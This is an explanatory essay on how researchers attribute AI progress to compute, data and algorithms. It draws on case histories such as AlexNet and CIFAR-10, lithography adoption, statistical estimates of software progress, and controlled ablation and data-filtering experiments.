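AlexNet also shows that the answer depends on what counts as a component. By Wissner-Gross's method, data arrived last, because in 2012 the convolutional network was more than 20 years old and ImageNet was three. But AlexNet also relied on graphics cards that went on sale in late 2010, after ImageNet, and on dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton's group, including Krizhevsky, introduced in 2012. If both are counted, the last component to arrive was an algorithm, dropout.

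### Small datasets and scarce compute

ImageNet was too large for most researchers to experiment on when it came out. Souza and colleagues argue that a much smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, let researchers make progress anyway. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Students labelled many of the images at a summer school in Toronto in August 2008, following a procedure that Krizhevsky had helped write.

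AlexNet's developers scaled their photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, giving each image 64 times as many pixels as one in CIFAR-10. They also used 20 times as many images, so one pass through their training set covered about 1,300 times as many pixels. A researcher with a single computer could try many designs on CIFAR-10 and then use scarce compute for the few that worked.

The Computer History Museum recounts that Krizhevsky's GPU program first trained networks on CIFAR-10, and that he then extended it to several GPUs and retrained on ImageNet. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told Souza and colleagues that researchers had learned tricks for training deeper networks by working on CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky could then apply to ImageNet. Rob Fergus, who helped create CIFAR-10, doubted that AlexNet would have happened without it.

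The dataset had to be neither too large nor too small. CIFAR-10 had as many training images as the older standard dataset of handwritten digits, so researchers could use similar networks on a harder problem. The related CIFAR-100 dataset divided the same number of images among 100 categories, leaving 600 per category, compared with 6,000 in CIFAR-10. Bengio recalled that accuracy on CIFAR-100 was much worse and that far fewer people used it.

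The interviews are good evidence of how researchers worked, but they took place more than a decade later. Souza and colleagues also could not interview Krizhevsky, Hinton or Vinod Nair, whom they regard as the dataset's creators. They did survey authors whose papers mention the CIFAR datasets. Of the 295 who replied, 76% called CIFAR-10 very or extremely important for the development of deep learning, but people who had chosen to use it were likely to think so.

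The third kind of evidence is a statistical comparison of 28,393 papers published from 2010 to 2022. Among papers from the first five years, those that named only CIFAR-10 received about twice as many patent citations as papers that did not use it, and 64% more scientific citations, after adjusting for differences such as the number of authors. For later papers, the gap in patent citations shrank to 44% and the gap in scientific citations disappeared. The early gap may simply reflect strong research groups adopting CIFAR-10 early. The comparison also excludes the 23 most-cited papers as too exceptional, so it mostly covers ordinary research rather than breakthroughs.

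Souza and colleagues also estimate how much compute each dataset requires, but these figures are hard to use. For human-level accuracy on CIFAR-10, the paper gives a laptop training time of 230 days in one place and about 10 seconds in another. The pixel counts and Krizhevsky's route to ImageNet better support the case for small datasets.

Small datasets such as CIFAR-10 make it harder to say which component arrived last. A developer needs compute for the final training run and for the many experiments before it. A small dataset reduces the compute needed for the experiments but not for the final run, so researchers can develop an algorithm years before they have enough compute to train it at full size.

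### New tools and old chemicals in chipmaking

*Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) provides a more systematic set of cases from outside AI. It studies lithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers. A lithography tool shines light or another form of energy through a mask, which carries the circuit pattern, onto a wafer coated with a resist, a chemical that reacts where the energy strikes it. Chipmakers who buy the tool can use it only with a suitable mask and resist.

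Between 1972 and 2009, ten new generations of semiconductor lithography tools came onto the market. Each could print finer details than the leading tool of the time, and customers knew this and wanted the improvement. Adner and Kapoor measured how many years passed between a generation's first sale and the year its market share overtook that of the old leader. Their sample includes failures as well as successes, while the AI cases include only successes.

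They sorted the ten cases by whether the new tool needed major advances in masks and resists and whether the old tool could still improve. They judged the first by counting articles on mask and resist problems in the industry's main journal, and measured the second from the specifications of later models of the old tool. They checked both against interviews with 32 industry experts.

| New tool needed major advances in masks or resists | Old tool kept improving | Cases | Years to overtake the old tool |
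|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4 | 3 on average |
| No | Yes | 1 | 7 |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | More than 11 on average |
| Yes | No | 2 | Never did |

One of the tools that took longest to succeed used 248-nanometre ultraviolet light instead of 365-nanometre light. It went on sale in 1988, but existing resists did not work well at the new wavelength. The number of conference papers about the problem peaked in 1994. Sales rose sharply as that number fell, and the tool became the market leader 11 years after its launch.

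Meanwhile the old tool improved. The smallest detail a lithography tool can print is

resolution = k₁ · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA describes the lens, and k₁ depends mainly on the mask and resist. With everything else equal, going from 365 to 248 nanometres makes the smallest detail 32% smaller. But a new kind of mask took the old tool from 500 nanometres to 350, a reduction of 30%. Chipmakers could get almost the same improvement without changing the light source, so the new tool had to be better than its designers had first planned before it was worth buying.

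Adner and Kapoor distinguish a technology's performance as developed from its performance as used. The 248-nanometre tool was already superior as developed when it went on sale, but chipmakers could not benefit until the resist was ready. Similarly, an AI model can score well on tests but have little value to a firm.

The pattern is clear, but it rests on ten cases in one industry, and slow adoption could have caused part of it. If a new tool is late, manufacturers have more time and reason to improve the old one, which then counts as a tool that kept improving. People also write more articles about problems that last longer. In the two cases in the last row, Adner and Kapoor had predicted a long delay followed by rapid adoption. The delay came, but a third technology, which could use existing masks and resists, took the market first.

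### From the order of arrival to a date

When people tried to do without a component, case histories can provide good evidence that it was necessary. The 248-nanometre tool is a strong example, because chipmakers had it for years but bought few until the resist improved. Dated records can also establish the order in which components arrived, if the historian dates every component by the same rule.

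A forecaster would also need to know how fast the missing component was improving and how much of it would be enough. An observer in 1988 could have identified the resist as the bottleneck without knowing that chemists would need most of the next decade, or that better masks would keep the old tool competitive in the meantime. By the end of 2010, anyone could obtain ImageNet, a suitable graphics card and the published work on convolutional networks. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition almost two years later, but a forecaster who knew only that these components were available could not have predicted whether the wait would be two years or six.

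## What the statistics of past progress attribute to each component

Case histories cover one system at a time, so researchers estimate each component's contribution across a whole field from records of many models' scores, release dates and training compute. They estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to software progress, because they cannot measure the quality of an algorithm directly.

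The size of that remainder affects forecasts. In the earlier example, effective compute has to rise 1,000-fold and training compute grows fourfold a year. The rise takes 3.3 years if software progress is twofold a year, and 1.9 years if it is tenfold.

### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

The simpler method is to pick a score, find the models that reached it, and plot the lowest training compute so far against the date. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. In a 2020 paper on the efficiency of neural networks, OpenAI researchers did this with AlexNet's score. They re-implemented 15 published image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

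The answer depends heavily on the score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) repeated the calculation at several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, this time counting only a program's first guess. The last column gives the paper's halving times as yearly rates.

| Accuracy | Months for the compute needed to halve | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9-fold |
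| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.7 | About 250,000-fold |

Software progress looks modest when measured against an easy score, because an old design can reach that score with somewhat more compute. When the score is hard, almost all the progress is attributed to software, because the old design might never reach it with any amount of compute.

Few models reach any given score, which makes the lines noisy. In an extreme case from Epoch AI's review of software progress, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to about 240 million-fold a year. The gap probably reflects differences between the two developers more than a month of progress.

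### Fitting a formula to every model

The other method uses all the models in the record, whatever their scores. Researchers write performance as a function of compute, data and release date, then find the coefficients that fit best. Erdil and Besiroglu used about a hundred image classifiers and obtained

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 · (year − 2012) + 0.063 · ln(data)

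Here σ is again the logistic function, and compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. The year is a proxy for the quality of the algorithms. If a 2015 classifier beats a 2012 classifier that had the same compute and number of photographs, the formula attributes the difference to three years of algorithmic progress.

Doubling compute adds 0.107 to C, and eight months add about the same, so algorithmic progress was worth a doubling of compute roughly every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to resampled versions of their data, this doubling time averaged nine months, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months. The year's coefficient in the data term was too small to distinguish from zero, so algorithmic progress seems to have helped mainly by making better use of compute.

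### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The formula doesn't directly give each component's share of the progress, because the benefit of one component depends on what is already in place. Consider a hypothetical 2020 classifier that used 1,000 times AlexNet's compute on the same number of photographs. The formula predicts 61% accuracy for AlexNet and 84% for the newer model, a gain of 23.4 percentage points. The split depends on which change comes first:

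| Order | Points credited to compute | Points credited to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then algorithms | 14.3 | 9.1 |
| Algorithms first, then compute | 5.7 | 17.7 |
| Average | 10.0 | 13.4 |

Whichever component is added second has less room to help, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among players. Compute gets 43% of the credit and algorithms 57%. With data as a third component, each Shapley value is an average over six possible orders.

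Erdil and Besiroglu calculated these shares for pairs of well-known classifiers:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | No change in data |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

In its own summary of the study, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of overall progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. Algorithms contributed more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

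A component's Shapley share can differ from the share of the gain that would be lost if that component had not improved. In the example, compute has a Shapley share of 43%, but a developer with the 2020 algorithms and only AlexNet's compute would lose 5.7 points, or 24% of the gain. Someone forecasting the effect of a chip shortage needs the 24% figure.

### From images to language

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It measured how well they predicted Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of newspaper text. The formula was

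loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

where N and D are the effective numbers of parameters and training tokens. Each is the actual number multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In the version they chose, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The published version gives a wider 90% interval, of about 2 to 22 months.

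The paper's best-known estimate, which extends this rate over several years, is that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute accounted for nearly 60% of that growth. Shapley values for pairs of models attributed a larger share to compute, between 60% and 95%, counting both bigger models and bigger datasets as compute.

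Small changes in the halving time greatly change the estimated gain over nine years. A halving time of 7.5 months gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, while 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold. The ends of the original interval give 190-fold and 17 million-fold. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain near 22,000-fold, and nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to make the comparison.

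The researchers also tried to estimate the contribution of a single invention, the transformer, by adding a term for whether a model used it. They estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, or nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The 95% interval ran from 3 to 46, and they recommend experiments for questions this specific.

### Newer and faster estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale to measure more than text prediction over a long period. It gives each of 179 models a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, choosing the numbers that best reproduce 1,324 published scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through models tested on both.

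Next they related capability to training compute:

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much a developer gains from more compute with an unchanged recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), each with four models of different sizes built with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Using this value, b for the leading models rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that rise with compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168) each year, so software progress was equivalent to about a sixfold annual increase in compute.

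This improves on the earlier formulas because a family of models with one recipe shows the effect of compute separately from the effect of the date. But the result depends on which family the slope comes from. Using LLaMA 2 gives fourfold progress a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the LLaMA 3.1 models gained so little from extra compute. Including statistical error, the estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

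The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year in total. Software therefore accounted for a little over half of that gain, based on the central estimates. The 2024 paper attributed a smaller share to algorithms, but it covered earlier years and measured only how well models predicted text.

Epoch AI's 2026 review collects these and other estimates. Its author's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year.

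| Source | What it measures | Yearly software progress | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Classifying photographs | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 (95% interval) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64 (90% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
| Epoch AI | Overall judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

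The estimates all indicate that software progress has been fast, and a simple comparison supports this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies two- to fivefold progress a year. But the estimates in the table allow only imprecise forecasts. In the 1,000-fold example, Epoch AI's range puts the crossing 1.3 to 3.3 years away.

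### Differences between developers

More data of the same kind would not necessarily narrow the ranges. If compute had risen fourfold every year and capability by one unit every year, a formula based only on compute would fit the data perfectly, and so would one based only on the date. Only AI models with unusually high or low compute for their date can help distinguish the effect of compute from that of time.

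Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, questions whether those unusual models are comparable with the rest. The formula in the 2024 paper treats every developer in a given year as equally skilled. Whitfill adds a term for the differences, and in simplified form the formula becomes

ln(loss) = constant − β · ln(data) − β_year · year − β · ε

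where ε is how much better a developer uses its data than the average developer that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year / β. Nobody records ε, so researchers leave it out of the fit.

If skilled developers also have the largest datasets, the fit attributes some of the effect of their skill to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. The bias reverses if skilled developers collect less data because they don't need as much to beat their rivals. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible.

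The estimates may be too high. Experiments that held the algorithm fixed put β at around 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 paper. Taken at face value, this difference means the paper overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Since the rate is a logarithmic growth rate, dividing it by nine would turn threefold progress a year into about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in other ways. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

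Whitfill also simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume. Even so, a co-author of the 2024 paper called the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's review.

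The 2025 method avoids part of this problem by comparing models within a family, but it still applies a slope from one company's models to every developer.

### What the remainder contains

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of the software progress measured in these estimates. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and machine-generated text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Epoch AI finds the argument partly persuasive. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have improved a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to attribute to changes in architecture alone.

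Some of the apparent gain from data comes from compute that the records leave out. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT model and took 3% as much compute to train. A record that counts only the small model's training shows a roughly thirtyfold software gain, although making the small model also required the compute used to train the large one.

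Distillation can't fully explain the rapid progress, because Ho and colleagues still found it after excluding models they knew to be distilled. Better data for mathematics or coding is also unlikely to explain the 2024 result, because the models were tested on predicting encyclopedia and newspaper text.

A better algorithm may help with many tasks, but data aimed at a benchmark may help mostly with that benchmark. A firm whose documents look nothing like the training material could then see much less improvement than the estimates suggest. Epoch AI thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

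Some controlled experiments have found scale-dependent gains, which can also inflate the remainder when developers buy more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the size of this effect depends on how one measures progress. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms every few months, which would keep the effect on their own figures small. This reasoning does not apply to estimates that span a decade.

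### Post-training and the choice of measure

None of the estimates fully accounts for post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they spend on it. Epoch AI cites a rough estimate that the first reasoning models improved scores on some science and mathematics tests as much as about ten times more training compute would have. Epoch AI's guess for a year of software progress is also a tenfold gain.

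A measure based on pretraining can miss much of the progress between models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score on the same index, 137 against 149. A study that measured progress by loss would find almost none in either comparison.

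Loss can also improve faster than measured capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's pretraining results in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to Radar Digital, measures of capability did not speed up as much. The loss figures alone cannot show whether the acceleration came from compute, data or algorithms.

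### Missing records

Predicting time horizons from training compute requires models for which both are known. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) looked for such models among 62 prominent systems, using evidence available by 12 August 2026. Of these systems, 43 had training compute estimates, 26 had METR time horizons, and only seven had both.

Which data are missing depends on whether a system's weights are public. All 35 systems whose weights anyone could download had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon and 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. The link between compute and capability is therefore hardest to see for the models that matter most to a forecast. Costa chose the systems for the audit, so the proportions would differ in a full census.

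Changes to the tests can also distort estimates of progress. Costa compared seven systems' results on METR's original time-horizon tasks and on the 2026 revision. On average, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake part of that difference for faster progress.

### Anthropic's account

Developers know how much compute they used, so their statements can fill some of these gaps. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

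backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, that the limit includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that a statement about most Claude models does not rule out that the largest used more.

If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models, they have probably underestimated software progress. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a model that reached its capability with a third of the assumed compute must have had software three times as efficient as estimated. This correction raises the yearly rate of software progress only if compute was overestimated more for recent models than for older ones, since overestimating both by the same factor leaves the rate unchanged.

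Kaplan's account is strong evidence that large gains in capability don't require equally large increases in training compute. Epoch AI also observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, but it thought better data was probably a larger cause than algorithms whose benefits grow with scale. We can't tell from a low compute total whether the gains came from better data or better algorithms.

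Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a chip shortage could slow even the progress that these statistics attribute to algorithms.

Outsiders have limited ways to check such accounts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

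## What controlled experiments show about interactions

Experiments can isolate the effect of one component, which records of past models can't do. An experimenter can train two models that differ in a single component, then a third that combines several changes, to see whether the gains multiply. The main drawback is that researchers outside the large AI companies can usually afford such comparisons only with models trained with a tiny fraction of the compute used for commercial ones.

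### Removing one improvement at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, reports ablation experiments on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, the researchers reversed one modern design choice and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Four of these choices separate the modern version from an approximation of the original 2017 Transformer.

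| Change since 2017 | Gain measured alone |
|---|---|
| Activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output) | 1.17 |
| Positional encoding (how the network represents word order) | 1.44 |
| Normalisation (how the network rescales signals between layers) | 2.0 |
| Learning-rate schedule (how the size of the training steps changes during a run) | Under 1.05 |

If the four separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than the 2017 version. When the researchers reversed all four changes at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, which reads text one token at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, but multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, so nearly all of the second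 shortfall comes from the same four changes.

The result suggests that the improvements reinforce each other, because the researchers measured each one by removing it from a finished design. Suppose an old model needs 100 units of compute, a model with either of two changes needs 80, and a model with both needs 50. Removing one change from the model with both raises its compute 1.6-fold. Multiplying the effects of the two removals predicts a 2.56-fold gain, which is more than the actual twofold gain and could be mistaken for a sign that the changes interfere with each other. Adding one change to the old model gives a 1.25-fold gain, and multiplying the gains from the two additions predicts a 1.56-fold gain, which is less than the actual one.

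The ablations are therefore evidence that the design choices are complements, meaning each helps more when the others are in place. Gundlach and colleagues compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Comparing curves fitted to many training runs gives 1.33, but comparing individual runs gives 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

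The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible, measures each improvement on top of the previous ones. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants made training 31 times faster. METR (2026) attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants imported from other research, 3.0 to techniques they adapted and 1.6 to new inventions. These factors multiply to about 32, which has to match the total, apart from rounding, because each record builds on the last. The contest gives a reliable total but doesn't show what any technique would have contributed in a different order.

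### Gains that grow with compute

The 7.9-fold gain applies to Transformers trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. To see how it changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, then fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

Here C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as C grows.

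| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017-style Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the four changes since 2017 give roughly the same gain at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so it needs about 21 times more compute (10 to the power 0.089/0.067) to improve as much as the 2017-style Transformer does with ten times more. The Transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in its compute.

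The other scale-dependent gain comes from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on a bigger model. Given ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would make the model 5.4 times as big and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers who trained the Chinchilla model found that the two should grow about equally. Under the Chinchilla formula, switching to the newer rule barely reduces the compute needed at 10²⁰ FLOP but cuts it 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. These savings are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and it is unclear how many developers had followed the earlier rule.

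Gundlach and colleagues then extended all the gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023.

| Source of gain over an LSTM | Factor | Share of total (in logs) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain. The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold progress a year. The 22,000-fold estimate from historical statistics is 6.5 times as large as the estimate from this reconstruction. The experiments did not vary data quality, so better data could explain some of the difference.

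The 2023 figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs, which used around 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, calls such a step heroic. Varying the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Better tuning might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers but few have tried to scale LSTMs.

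The fitted curves put the Transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 budgets. The paper also cites an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues of 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which gives the curves some support at intermediate scales. The evidence that the advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023.

Scale-dependent gains also make the measured rate of progress depend on the reference model. Suppose developers train a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and change nothing from one model to the next except to increase the training compute. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it makes no progress relative to ordinary Transformers because its advantage over them stays at twofold. The more recent reference is better for forecasting how far next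 year's models will surpass this year's.

The twofold figure may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates the gain from a mixture of experts at 7-fold with 10²² FLOP and another that estimates it at 20-fold with 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works better at larger scales, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has published a clean measurement of this effect.

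A slowdown in compute growth would reduce scale-dependent progress even if researchers kept working at the same pace. The 63% annual efficiency gain relative to LSTMs assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If compute only doubled each year, the gain for the same series would be about 27%. This is separate from the effect of a chip shortage on experiments. For comparison, Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithmic progress is about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held constant.

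Small experiments can also mislead developers about which improvements to adopt. A method that barely helps a small model may be valuable in a large one, and the reverse happens too. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that looked good at small scale but disappointed at large scale.

### Better recipes and better data

Patel and Han varied data and model design together for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked to by Reddit users, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and trained some at other budgets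 between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Patel and Han compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset most resembled that text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

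If these gains multiplied, changing both would cut the compute 44-fold. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. The predicted gain is therefore about three times too high, similar to the error in the LSTM comparison, where it was 2.7 times too high.

The meaning of the shortfall depends on how Patel and Han measured each gain. If they started from the 2019 combination and improved either the data or the recipes, then better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain on the old data but only about 1.25-fold on the new data, and data and recipes would be partial substitutes. If they started from the 2025 combination and downgraded one or the other, the reasoning from the ablations applies and the two would be complements.

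Patel and Han nevertheless concluded that the gains were mostly independent. They fitted a formula to the 49 scores:

score = average + recipe effect + data effect

It explained 88% of the variation, leaving 12% for interactions and noise.

The score gain from combining improvements can equal the sum of their separate score gains even when the combined compute gain is less than the product of their separate compute gains. Score gains compare models at the same compute budget, whereas a compute gain measures how far a developer can cut an improved model's budget before its score falls to the old level. Additive score gains would imply multiplicative compute gains if scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every combination of improvements.

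Suppose that, at a given amount of compute, better data raises a model's score by four points, a better recipe raises it by two, and both together raise it by six. Suppose also that any model loses two points when its compute is cut to a quarter, four when it is cut to an eighth, and six when it is cut to a twelfth. The recipe then offsets a fourfold cut in compute, so its compute gain is 4. The data has a gain of 8, and the combination has a gain of 12, not 32. The compute gains don't multiply, even though the points add, because each further loss of two points takes a smaller proportional cut in compute.

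The 88% figure could also hide an interaction, because it describes the whole grid, while the joint gain depends only on two corners, the oldest and newest combinations. A formula can fit most of the 49 scores well and still overestimate the newest combination's score. Patel and Han trained each combination only once, so some of the remaining 12% is probably due to chance.

They doubt that the division between data and recipes would hold at larger scales. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so filtering helps it a lot, but many design improvements were meant to keep very large training runs stable and affordable, which matters little at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a dataset that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText on these benchmarks but might have done better on a coding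 test. Most of the datasets were drawn from the same collection of web pages, so the experiment did not test machine-generated data or expert-written material.

### Filtering that stops helping

Other experiments support the suspicion that data filtering matters less for large models. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports tests on models that match images with captions. With the smallest compute budget, keeping only the top 10–20% of the data gave the best results, and keeping 40% gave the worst. With more compute, training on the strictest selection meant repeating the same examples many times, and the benefit faded quickly.

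In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models with 15 million to a billion parameters for different numbers of steps. The raw text gave the worst results with little compute, and gave the best results only when the model had at least 330 million parameters and enough compute.

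The larger models could even learn from damaged text. Mohri and colleagues took extra documents, shuffled the words in each one, and added them to the training data. These documents made the smallest model worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than it did without them, perhaps because a shuffled sentence about Paris and France still shows that the two words are related.

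In these experiments, developers with more compute have less need to filter their data. Transformers show the opposite pattern, since their advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. But compute substitutes for filtering only when data is scarce enough that a model goes through it many times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a 240-trillion-token collection of raw web text would take about 10³⁰ FLOP to beat training on text selected by one standard filter. That is 10,000 times the 10²⁶ operations that Kaplan gave as the ceiling for most Claude models released in 2026, so filtering should remain worthwhile for some time.

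### One model with different tooling

Tooling experiments are much cheaper, because they need no new training run. They can therefore include the strongest commercial models.

The older evidence suggested that tooling and model scale are complements. Davidson and colleagues collected results from other papers and found that most of the techniques they studied improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. But several techniques helped only large models. Showing a model a few solved examples did little for small versions of GPT-3, and asking a model to reason step by step usually helped more as models grew. Davidson and colleagues did not determine how the gains would change with further scaling or how much the techniques could add when combined.

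Some of these techniques are also expensive to use. Generating 100 answers to each mathematics problem and picking the best had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26 but made each final answer about 200 times as costly. Such a technique can raise a system's capability while moving it further from its deployment threshold.

The clearest recent comparisons use ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games whose rules the player has to work out. The score reflects how efficiently a model completes the levels compared with people. The tester connects the model to the games through a program called a harness, which also determines what the model can remember between moves.

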